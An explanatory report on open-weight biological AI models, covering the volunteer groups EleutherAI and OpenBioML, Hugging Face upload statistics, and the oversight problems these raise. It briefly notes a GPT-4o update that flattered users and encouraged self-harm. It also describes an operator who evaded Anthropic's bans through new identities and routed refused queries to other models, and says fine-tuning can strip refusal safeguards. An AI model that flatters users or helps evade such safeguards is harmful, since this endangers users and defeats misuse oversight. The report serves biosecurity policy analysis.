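# Pseudonymous and informal open-source AI communities, and the oversight of biological AI models

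## How open AI models are shared, and why it matters who builds biological ones

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and some code for running them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the finished file can run the model and change it. Some developers keep the file on their own servers, while others publish it. A model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight, whether or not its training data and code are also public. Most biological AI models, which predict or design things like proteins and DNA, are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some people who adapt and share open models use invented names and belong to no organisation. If one of them built a biological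 model with dangerous abilities, it isn't obvious who would notice or whom to contact about it.

### From one upload to many copies

In 2025 OpenAI trained a language model, gpt-oss-120b, and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. Like GitHub and Civitai, Hugging Face is a hosting site, where users upload and download models. OpenAI also posted a model card, a developer's description of a model's origin, uses and limits. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the downloads at over 3 million a month and compares the release with an update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. When outside testers found in April 2025 that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because deleting the page would not remove the copies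 people have already downloaded.

Suppose a stranger downloads the file because she wants a model that is good at Portuguese tax law. She collects thousands of examples and trains the model further on them. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes far less computing than the original training. She uploads the result under a username. The result is a derivative model, which is a model made from another by fine-tuning, compression, merging or repackaging. Its card contains whatever she chose to write, possibly nothing. Someone else compresses her model to fit on a laptop and uploads that version. A third user then merges the compressed version with a different model.

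OpenAI sees none of this. The first misuse risk listed in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is that, after release, a developer can't watch how people use the model or trace an abuse back to its source. The stranger may also not know that she has weakened the model's safeguards, the measures that lower the chance of misuse, such as its training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can do this even when the data is ordinary. If OpenAI later corrects a flaw, each downstream user decides whether to adopt the correction.

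Casper and colleagues treat identifying a model after a few rounds of modification as a research question. Researchers have developed statistical tests for whether two models share an ancestor, and have reconstructed family trees from model weights alone. Developers can also train an identifying mark into a model. These methods link model files to one another but don't identify a person.

Openness also has large benefits. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, a hospital can run a model without sending patient records anywhere, and speakers of small languages can adapt a model that no company would adapt for them. Tse and colleagues endorse the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models and so has a stake in the answer, but few researchers dispute the benefits.

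### Open, pseudonymous and informal

Discussions of this subject often conflate three terms. An open model is one that anyone can download. A pseudonymous person acts under a lasting name that isn't publicly tied to a legal identity, whereas an anonymous person uses no lasting name. An informal community builds things together without a legal entity, a membership list or officers who are responsible for it.

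Openness, pseudonymity and informality can each occur without the others. A company with a registered address made the open model gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher at what Anthropic took to be a credible institution who used its closed model, Claude, for weeks under a pseudonym, through an email account with an auto-generated username. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) mentions amateur scientists who build their own laboratories. A few friends who share such a laboratory, know each other's real names and publish no model are an informal community, but neither pseudonymous nor open.

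The difference between pseudonymous and informal developers matters for oversight. A pseudonymous developer may have an employer with a safety office and a legal department. An informal group whose members all use their real names may have no officer who can receive a letter on its behalf. Hosting sites also have unaffiliated developers, whose accounts are not tied to any organisation and who may or may not use their real names. A blank affiliation field is weak evidence about an account's owner.

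### What biological models do

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues) defines biological AI models as those trained on, or able to meaningfully manipulate, substantial quantities of biological data. The data are mostly protein or DNA sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold uses the sequence of a protein's building blocks to predict the protein's folded shape. With RFdiffusion, a scientist specifies what a protein should do, such as attach to a certain target, and the model proposes a structure for it. Other models estimate a sequence's properties, such as whether a mutation will stop a protein from working. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants of the virus would escape immunity and to speed up vaccine work (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and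 biosecurity*). Biologists call such an ability dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends.

A general language model such as ChatGPT reads and writes sentences, so it can discuss biology, explain a method or suggest why an experiment failed. A biological model typically takes in a sequence or a structure and returns another, or a score. Refusal, the most familiar safeguard, therefore hardly applies to it. Chan and colleagues point out that such a model has no representation of what its user intends, so it has no basis for declining a request. Developers can instead leave hazardous data out of the training set so that the model learns less about the hazard (data exclusion), or give the model only to users who meet set conditions, such as having their identity checked (managed access). Google DeepMind, for example, restricts its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers.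 Managed access works only while the developer keeps control of the weights.

The two kinds of model also come from different developers. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, observed that a few rich companies were building the large language models, while many university groups and some companies were building biological design tools and mostly publishing them. He expected the dangers to differ too, with language models helping people with little expertise do what experts could already do, and design tools extending what experts could do. The distinction is less clear now because language models can operate biological tools on a user's behalf, and Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude designed working proteins on its own.

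Only a small part of this worries biosecurity researchers. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to start with abilities that could help someone create a transmissible agent capable of causing a pandemic in people, or something comparable in animals or plants. Broadly, these abilities help make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape existing immunity. A toxin can kill many people, but it doesn't spread between them. They also advise against testing models on a fixed list of known pathogens, since biologists can now move parts from one organism to another. Chan and colleagues add the ability to disguise a dangerous sequence from the companies that check DNA orders. As of September 2026, they knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments had confirmed that it worked.

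### How much AI adds to the risk

The main doubt about the risk from biological AI models is based on the equipment, materials and practical skill a person needs to make anything from a digital design. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published studies and concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. Two of those studies compared planning with a language model to planning with the internet alone, and neither found a statistically significant advantage from using the model.

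The best experimental evidence came a year later, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, working on tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

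So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the team pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered that chance somewhat or more than doubled it.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, then re-examined the participants' notebooks for one of the tasks. In the original coding, 56 people with language models had chosen the right materials but only 12 had finished, so it looked as though most had failed at the hands-on work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had actually used the right materials with the right method, which means 41% of those people finished. Many of the others had gone wrong on a problem they could have solved at a desk, where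 the models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

Jia and colleagues, who like Rodriguez write for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, go further. They argue that beginners learn basic techniques in weeks or months, and that expert judgement takes years but isn't needed for the simplest routes to harm. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also deny that unwritten laboratory know-how is a dependable barrier. These arguments rest on experience and history, and repeating the trial with current models would provide stronger evidence. Language models already help novices greatly with tasks done entirely at a computer. In one 2026 study cited by Chan and colleagues, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

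All of these experiments tested language models. Pannu and colleagues found no study that measured how much a model trained on biological data adds to the risk. A trial with novices wouldn't settle the question, because the people best placed to use a protein-design tool already have laboratory experience. Despite their doubts, Peppin and colleagues recommend paying more attention to models built for biology and less to general ones.

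### Why an overseer wants to know the builder

A regulator, a research funder, a university's safety committee or the hosting site might oversee a biological model. Any of them can do more if it knows who built the model. It can ask what went into the training data, which often only the builder knows. It can also warn the builder about possible misuse before release, which takes little effort. Most scientists who build these models are thinking about medicine, and some will not have considered what else the model could do.

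It can also inspect models before release. Pannu and colleagues want these evaluations done, and report that more than 100 people, many of them academic developers, have signed a voluntary commitment to carry them out. However, in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

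A legal duty has to apply to someone. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations, a measure of the computing used in training). The order was revoked in January 2025, but any successor would also need a developer to apply to. The owner of an untraceable account is harder to deter, because they have much less to lose from a reckless release than a scientist with a post, grants and a reputation.

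A fair objection is that the builder is often not the person to fear. A laboratory may publish a model in good faith, and a stranger may misuse it three years later. Knowing which laboratory built the model won't help anyone find the stranger. Knowing who the builder is helps most before release, when the builder can still change the model or hold it back, and after release it is mainly useful for getting information.

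### What a company can see when its model is closed

People use a closed model through an interface, and every request passes through the company's servers. Anthropic described five cases from 2026 and the months before in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. The company investigated, banned the accounts and, in at least one case, informed government authorities and other AI companies. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company identified about 35 research efforts of possible concern over one 30-day period. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists in its five cases meant harm, but it could at least see what they were doing and assess it.

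Anthropic saw only part of the activity. One operator, who resold access to researchers in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, returned within days of being banned and soon had accounts under new identities. The operator also set up the service so that questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' models. In a separate case, which involved surveillance rather than biology, Anthropic banned a developer, but the ban didn't affect the finished product, which ran on a model installed at the customer's premises. Every user of an open-weight model is in the same position as that customer, so the builder may be the only person in the chain whom an overseer has any prospect of finding.

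### What an overseer has to find out

An overseer of open biological models needs to establish which models exist, who made them, what they were made from, and what they can do.

It is hard to find out which biological AI tools exist. One count lists more than 1,100, but a count can cover only tools that somebody has published and described. It can also be hard to say who made a model, because the person who trained the original, the person who fine-tuned it and the person who uploaded the latest copy may be three strangers. To know what a model was made from, an overseer has to identify both the parent model and the data. Testing the weights may reveal the parent, but the overseer mostly depends on the builder's word for the data.

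Experiments to find out what a model can do are still crude. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can pass some sequence-based tests by picking up simple statistical patterns, without understanding the biology. Results also apply only to the version tested. Fine-tuning by a stranger may add an ability that the original lacked, so Casper and colleagues want developers to test open models both before and after deliberately modifying them. Among developers of the most advanced open-weight models, they knew of only OpenAI having reported testing a modified version before a release, for gpt-oss.

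Several bodies can act on information about a biological model, but their powers hardly overlap. A hosting site can take down a page, an employer can discipline a scientist, a regulator can fine a company within its jurisdiction, and a firm that makes DNA can turn down an order. The body that learns something alarming about a model may therefore not be the one that can do anything about it.

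## EleutherAI and OpenBioML: research groups run from chat servers

In July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a chat server for people who wanted a public equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had recently announced and kept on its own servers. They used Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players, where anyone can set up a server. The group soon took the name EleutherAI. In early 2022 its volunteers released what was then the largest English language model available to the public. EleutherAI still had no legal entity, so nobody was formally responsible for the model.

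### Volunteers and donated computing

Most of EleutherAI's early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by five members about how the group worked. The group's history of its first year consists largely of chat logs and jokes, and many people appear in it only under a handle, or online username. One contributor, Charles Foster, described a collaboration between people "most of whom have never met or who go by pseudonyms".

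OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the group assembled its own, an 800-gigabyte collection of text called the Pile. Leahy already had access to Google's AI chips through a research programme. In January 2021 the group announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would supply the processors for a model the size of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would publish the weights, try to make a smaller version that was easier to run, and thank CoreWeave prominently. Neither side paid the other. A global chip shortage delayed the processors, so members used spare Google chips to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Phang and colleagues credit GPT-J to just two people. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022, with 20 billion weights. Black, who announced it on the EleutherAI server, said it had taken a year of shipping delays and debugging.

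Training a large model from scratch took so much computing that the volunteers needed donors, and the main donors were identifiable companies, including CoreWeave and Google. An overseer could have asked those companies what the chips were for, even without knowing any volunteer's legal name. This works only for large training runs, because someone who fine-tunes an existing model may not need a donor.

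### How projects started and who got the credit

EleutherAI had no formal membership. Anyone could join the server, and anyone who considered themselves a member was one. Phang and colleagues explain that a project usually began when somebody read a new paper and wanted to test an idea or build something. That person ran the first experiments alone, recruited volunteers if the results looked promising, and then asked for a share of the group's pooled computing resources. The project might also get its own channel, where other people on the server could follow the work and offer help.

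Phang and colleagues don't describe a committee that approved projects or a rule for sharing computing power. Some people clearly had more influence than others. For example, when the group needed a permanent name, few members voted, and Leahy announced what "we" had decided.

Releases could be casual too. The weights of the first two language models, both named GPT-Neo, sat on hard drives for several months because the members considered them practice. They released the weights in March 2021 and were surprised that people cared. Yet the group worried about AI more than most. It ran reading groups on AI safety and argued publicly that independent researchers could study the dangers of large models only if they had access to some. Phang and colleagues write that the group thought seriously about each major release, but they admit that it couldn't examine every conversation in the same way.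 It relied on members to judge what dual-use information was responsible to share in its channels.

Contributors received credit mainly as authors. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper has 17 authors, nearly all listed under what look like ordinary personal names. Papers credited smaller contributions in the acknowledgements. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), an EleutherAI paper, thanks three people for spotting errors in the results, one of them known only as Gurkenglas.

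Outsiders could take an idea from the open channels and publish it before the people working on it did. Volunteers also lost interest, delivered late or left. This is a nuisance for a research group and a bigger problem for anyone who later has questions about a model, because the only person who remembers how a dataset was assembled may no longer be active.

### From a server to an institute

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023 because, it explained, most contributors couldn't keep up advanced research on top of a forty-hour working week, and many core members had already left for jobs or companies of their own. More than twenty regular contributors could now do research full-time. Shivanshu Purohit, one of the institute's first leaders, told The NonProfit Times that the new status also allowed it to take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI, among others.

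The announcement named three people who would run the institute and gave their handles, identifying @AI_WAIFU as Curtis Huebner. It also promised a board of directors and provided an email address. Previously, an outsider with a complaint about a model had to find a sympathetic moderator, who could do little beyond removing someone from the server. The institute could sign contracts and receive legal notices, and it had a person to speak for it. Stella Biderman, its executive director, addressed a group of US senators on its behalf in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*.

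Forming an institute gave EleutherAI only limited control over its community and models. It currently has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, and its Discord server still does not clearly separate them from outside collaborators. The institute can discipline employees, but the most it can do to volunteers is remove them. It also cannot recall GPT-J, which thousands of people downloaded before the institute existed. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* now advertises fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity handles money for a group that has no legal entity. An informal community that accepts gains at least one organisation that knows, or should know, who its members are.

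### OpenBioML

EleutherAI began working on biology the day it announced the CoreWeave deal, when Phil Wang (lucidrains) and Eric Alcaide (hypnopump) started to rebuild AlphaFold 2, then the current version of Google DeepMind's protein-folding model. Their channel attracted biologists and chemists, and by June 2021 it had outgrown EleutherAI's Discord and moved to a server of its own. OpenBioML grew out of that second server. Like EleutherAI, it was an open Discord community of volunteers who used computing provided by a sponsor.

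Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, sponsored OpenBioML. According to The Decoder's *Stability AI invests in artificial intelligence for biomedicine*, the company gave OpenBioML access to a cluster with more than 5,000 high-end Nvidia processors, reportedly enough to train up to ten models like AlphaFold 2. OpenBioML had three projects. DNA-Diffusion would generate stretches of DNA that control gene activity in a chosen type of cell. BioLM, a joint effort with EleutherAI, would train language models on biological and chemical data to generate protein sequences, among other things. LibreFold would make protein-folding models easier for other researchers to train and modify.

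OpenBioML's Hugging Face page lists "reproducing closed-source research" among its aims. In practice the main target was AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had already made open source by the time OpenBioML announced its projects. Someone worried about biological misuse could read the phrase as a plan to undo other people's safeguards, but it better describes what outsiders later did with AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind did restrict.

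The project leaders were also easy to find. Luca Pinello, a pathology professor at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, ran DNA-Diffusion, and researchers at University College London, Harvard and Stockholm ran LibreFold. OpenBioML was an informal community, but scientists with institutional jobs directed much of its work.

DNA-Diffusion became a conventional academic project. The team posted a preprint, *DNA-Diffusion* (2024), and published the study in *Nature Genetics* in December 2025. By then it was a project of the hospital system Mass General Brigham and the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health and the hospital system. According to the Broad Institute's *AI generates short DNA sequences that show promise for gene therapies*, the researchers tested more than 5,800 of the model's sequences in the laboratory.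 Some switched a protective gene back on in leukaemia cells.

Ecosyste.ms' *dnadiffusion*, an automatic index of the project's code repository, lists 22 accounts that contributed changes. Two are bots, at least two people appear twice, and several accounts show only a handle. The index identifies academics by email address and counts only two of the 22 as academic. It does not count Pinello, the professor in charge of the project, because he contributed from an address outside his university and hospital.

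OpenBioML's *LibreFold AF2 reproduction*, the model card for its version of AlphaFold 2, is a template that nobody filled in. The sections for intended uses, limitations and training data contain only the word "Text". It is harder to establish what came of BioLM. OpenBioML seems to have become inactive, since its activity page on Hugging Face showed no update for almost two years. Anyone with a question about the LibreFold upload now would get no help from the card, and their best hope would be to write to the universities.

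OpenBioML's statement of its aims, the launch coverage and the LibreFold card don't mention a review of biological risk. Somebody may have raised the subject on Discord, or a university may have looked at the work, but there is no public record of either. The apparent lack of review probably did no harm in the case of DNA-Diffusion, because a model that writes 200-letter switches for human genes is far from having the pandemic-related abilities that Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test first. A model that generates many kinds of proteins deserves a closer look, and BioLM set out to build one. OpenBioML had no visible procedure for distinguishing between these two kinds of model.

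### Why people use handles, and why others trust them

Many handles do not hide the user's identity. Discord and GitHub ask each user to pick a username, and Wang and Alcaide worked under theirs while the group published their names, so they were not pseudonymous in the strict sense.

Others want to keep the two identities separate, usually for ordinary reasons. EleutherAI's discussions were public and searchable, so a member who posted under a legal name left a permanent record that any stranger or future employer could read. A current employer could be a bigger worry, because many members wrote code for a living and a company might forbid the hobby, claim to own the results or object to an employee helping to build a free competitor. A handle also lets people judge work without knowing its author's age, nationality or education. This mattered at EleutherAI, where Phang and colleagues saw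 newcomers with little computer science and no research background become core contributors, or even lead projects, within weeks.

Pseudonymous contributors earn trust by building a record under one handle. Each change to a shared program carries a date and a username, as do reviewers' comments. A maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in, can look back over someone's last fifty contributions and see whether they worked. Contributors have a reason to behave well, because a new handle would have no record. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a meeting on the security of government software. Participants observed that buyers of commercial software have to trust the vendor, while users of open-source software trust the code and the process that produced it. They still wanted to know who the developers were.

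### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free data compression program that much other Linux software depends on. For years Lasse Collin maintained it alone, unpaid, in his spare time. In October 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless patch, and more patches followed. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, reconstructed the next two and a half years from the project's emails and code changes. Tan reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions and did a lot of dull work on documentation and translations.

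In the spring of 2022 other accounts began to complain on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should bring in another maintainer. Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, reports that many people believe these accounts were sock puppets, extra identities the attacker created to bully Collin. Collin replied that Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of the year Tan was publishing releases, had moved the project to GitHub under an organisation Tan had set up, and had become the default contact for bug reports.

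Tan began adding the backdoor in January 2024, and it went out in a release in late February. On many Linux systems, XZ Utils loads alongside the program that handles remote logins. The backdoor would have let anyone with a certain secret key get into such a machine without a password. Tan then urged the organisations that package Linux to adopt the new version quickly.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on his test system were using too much processing power. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced his findings on 29 March 2024. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) stressed that he was not a security researcher. The backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux, and as far as anyone knows the attacker never used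 the backdoor.

Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious changes by Tan. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), most of Tan's other contributions remain in the program because there is nothing wrong with them. A good record shows that someone can do the work and has so far done it honestly, but it doesn't reveal their motives. Przymus and Durieux doubt that a maintainer could have told Tan from a keen volunteer at the time. Even in hindsight, they can't tell whether another account, which contributed a feature the backdoor needed and later fell silent, belonged to a genuine volunteer.

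Requiring real names would have changed nothing unless somebody had checked documents, because "Jia Tan" looks like a real name. Even that check might have failed. Corbet thinks it plausible, though unproven, that a state was behind the attack, and a state can supply documents for a false identity.

The case is also weak evidence of how often pseudonymous people betray a project, because it is one attack on a program with a single tired maintainer. Corbet points out that the trust that free software depends on has proved justified almost every time, and that paid maintainers welcome help from strangers too.

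For AI communities, the closest parallel is a volunteer who patiently gains the group's trust, then secretly adds something to a training dataset or uses the group's pooled computing for a project the others don't understand. EleutherAI's way of working in its early years made both possible. Tan had to deceive Collin because the targets were the people who already used Collin's program. A person who wants to build a dangerous biological model has less need of such patience, because they can fine-tune a model on a rented machine without earning anybody's trust.

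### Whether anyone is watching

EleutherAI's members answered worries of this kind by saying that they worked in full view. Phang and colleagues borrow a maxim from open-source programmers: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The argument has some merit. Outsiders could follow an EleutherAI model from the first idea to the release, which few companies would allow, and Gurkenglas and others did catch mistakes before publication.

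XZ Utils was a public project too. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers in the weeks when Tan was planting the backdoor, and 322 after Freund raised the alarm. Tan also put one part of the backdoor only in the packaged release, so even a careful reader of the public code would have missed that part. Corbet describes two common verdicts on the episode, that openness worked and that everyone was extremely lucky, and accepts both. Freund noticed the slow logins by luck, but he could trace their cause only because he was free to inspect the software.

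Open weights are harder to investigate than ordinary software. Freund could trace a delay through the program to the instructions that caused it. Nobody can read a biological model's weights that way, and an unexpected ability wouldn't slow the model down, so an investigator would have to suspect the ability and test for it.

Public access also helps oversight only if someone is interested enough to look. Anyone with a Hugging Face account can post on the discussion page for the LibreFold upload, but the page is empty. To monitor such a group usefully, a person would need to understand both protein models and pathogens, and spend evenings reading the chat of a group that might never build anything worrying. No one had that job at EleutherAI or, as far as the public record shows, at OpenBioML.

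Groups can also choose how much of their work to make public. Phang and colleagues mention two others from the same period that worked less publicly. BigScience, which built a large multilingual language model, used an invitation-only chat space, and LAION, which collects image datasets, did much of its research on a second, private Discord server. Neither had anything sinister to hide, but a group that did could open a private server in a few minutes, and outsiders would first hear of its model when someone uploaded it.

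## Hugging Face: who uploads models and what the site knows about them

A group that works in private has to become visible when it wants strangers to use its model, most likely on Hugging Face. The site has more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, which announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

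The companies still aim to close the sale in the first half of 2027 and need regulators to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), published on 4 December. Huang has promised that the site will keep accepting open models from every developer. He says Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things, but he announces no change in who may upload.

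Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department is asking, among other things, whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Such centralization might help those overseeing biological models, because one American company holds account records on a large share of the people who publish open models.

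### Whose models people download

The best evidence on the developers who upload models to Hugging Face comes from the company's logs. The public can see each model's downloads for only the past 30 days, but Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, obtained weekly download figures from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the paper's nine authors work for Hugging Face.

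Raw download counts are misleading because software often fetches models automatically. The team therefore counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the site, which together had 2.2 billion downloads. Four trained annotators also examined by hand the 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. These models account for about half of all downloads.

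Download counts can also overstate how much people use old models. One popular program downloads a small 2022 language model every time its developers run their automatic tests, although hardly anyone uses that model. For many of their figures, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only models that were less than a year old when downloaded.

Models from unaffiliated users received 33.8% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Models from organisations that are international or exist mainly online received 23.8%, those from Chinese organisations 17.1%, and those from US organisations 15.8%. More than half of the downloads were therefore of models from developers to whom the researchers assigned no country. The researchers looked up headquarters for organisations only and deliberately did not try to locate individuals, to protect their privacy, so some of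 these people may be very easy to find.

Longpre and colleagues also sorted downloads by type of developer. The periods differ from those above, so the figures for unaffiliated users don't match exactly.

| Share of downloads (%) | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Community groups | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
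| Universities | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Non-profits | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Most of the change had happened by 2023, and Longpre and colleagues link it to image generation. After Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022, thousands of people trained and shared small add-ons that made it draw in a particular style, such as watercolour landscapes. Making one takes a decent graphics card and some images, while training a useful protein model usually also takes some knowledge of biology. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that unaffiliated users have a similar share of biological models.

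Unaffiliated developers are not necessarily pseudonymous. Longpre and colleagues classed developers as unaffiliated wherever no organisation appeared to be connected with a model's release. The category therefore includes both a professor who uploads from a personal account under her full name and someone who often changes pseudonyms. The download figures do not show how many unaffiliated developers are hard to identify.

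### Biological models in the figures

The study also can't show what share of the site's models are biological. The annotators could record a model's input as text, image, video, speech, table or "other", and had a similar list for its output. A protein sequence is a string of letters, so a protein model might have been recorded as text or "other", along with many models unrelated to biology.

Better categories would have helped only a little, because the annotators examined only the most popular models, about 0.15% of those on the site. To estimate the share of biological models properly, someone would have to draw a random sample from the whole site, including models nobody downloads, and find out what each one does. For many models, that would take more than reading the model card.

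### Accounts that repackage other people's models

The name on a model's page often belongs to someone who did not train it. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries between the original developers and users, who take a model that a company has published, compress it or convert it to the format a certain program needs, and upload the result. One of these intermediaries, lmstudio-community, had the largest share of downloads for models created in the year to August 2025, at 16.4%. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that trained some of the year's most popular models, came second with 9.6%.

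Demand for smaller versions of models comes from the size of the newest ones. The average size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few very large models raised the average, and ordinary users can run those only after somebody has made them smaller.

Three intermediaries together accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads, so an overseer could reach many users by writing to a few such accounts. But an account that compressed a model may know nothing about the data used to train it. It may not have worked from the original model either, since Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

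Even the names can be uninformative. After the correction for old models, the ten most downloaded models of the whole period include "fav_models", "misc" and "dependencies". A model with many millions of downloads can have a name like "misc", so searching the site for names that sound biological will not find every biological model.

In May 2026 Hugging Face added a button that hides all derivative models and shows only the originals (Hugging Face, 2026). This should help anyone looking through new base models, since there are far fewer of them than derivatives. But the button presumably relies on information attached to each upload, and Longpre and colleagues used human annotators partly because the site's data often didn't show what a model was derived from. If an uploader doesn't mention the parent model, the derivative may well appear as an original.

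### What the 200-download limit leaves out

Longpre and colleagues kept 851,000 models in their study of popularity, and these had 97.6% of all downloads. They left out about 1.03 million models, or 55% of those on the site, which together had 2.4% of downloads, an average of roughly 50 each. Ignoring rarely downloaded models was reasonable for a study of popularity, but someone looking for a dangerous biological model needs to consider them.

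Most of the models that the study leaves out for having too few downloads are probably homework, failed experiments and duplicates, but some may be useful to a small field. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher fine-tunes a protein model to improve one family of industrial enzymes, and perhaps forty laboratories could use it. If each downloads it once or twice and a few curious students do the same, everybody it was meant for has a copy, but with 90 downloads it doesn't appear in the study.

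A model with a worrying ability could have few downloads because few people would know what to do with it. Download counts show how far a model has spread, which matters a lot when the harm is something like fake pictures of real people. With pandemic agents, a single download by the wrong person could matter more than a million by other people. But if someone raises the alarm when a model has only 30 downloads, removing it from the site may still keep it from most of the people who would have wanted it.

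The study also leaves out models that were not public when the researchers collected their data, such as one posted in 2023 and deleted a month later, or anything in a private repository (the folder that holds a model's files and their history). It is more than a year old, and the site has since added at least 1.1 million models, over a third of its present total.

### Developers who work alone

*The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) examined Hugging Face at an earlier point, when it had 348,181 models. More than 70% of them already had no downloads, and 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. If the study used the site's public counts, which cover only the past 30 days, some of the models with no downloads may have had users earlier.

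Osborne and colleagues also mapped a network of around 100,000 developers, linking those who had contributed to the same model's repository. Of these developers, 89% had no link to anyone else. An earlier study they cite found an average of 1.18 developers per model, although some large collaborative models had as many as 20.

The typical uploader on Hugging Face publishes a model without consulting anyone, whereas a new project at EleutherAI at least needed other volunteers. No second person has reviewed the model before it appears, and if the uploader stops answering messages, the page lists no colleague to contact instead.

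The figure of 89% probably exaggerates how solitary these people are, because the network contains only contributions made on the site itself. If a six-person laboratory or a Discord group has one member upload everything, the network shows a single isolated account. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge, in their review of research on ordinary open-source software, that much collaboration happens outside the repository, where this kind of analysis can't detect it. The snapshot is also old, and the site has since grown more than eightfold. It would be more useful to know how many of the isolates belong to a group elsewhere, but the site's data can't show that.

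### How much developers write down

The uploader is often the only person to ask about a model, so the model card matters, but many uploaders write very little on it. Longpre and colleagues' annotators checked whether each model's main training datasets were both named and public. The share of downloads going to models that met this standard fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Over the same period, the share going to models with no information about their data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

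Part of this fall may come from how the annotators treated derivative models. They considered only the data used for the modification, so if someone adapted a fully documented model and did not mention any new data, the annotators marked the result as undisclosed. A compressed copy often involves no new data to disclose, and compressed models' share of downloads rose from almost nothing in 2022 to 12.2% in 2025. The growth of repackaging could therefore have lowered the figure even if the developers of original models became no more secretive.

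Other basic information is missing too. Models without a stated licence accounted for 31.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 17.3% in 2022 and before. For 10.6%, the documentation did not make clear what kind of input the model takes or what it produces. These figures cover only the popular models, whose developers have the most reason to write a decent card. The million models below the 200-download limit are probably documented less well, though the team did not read their cards.

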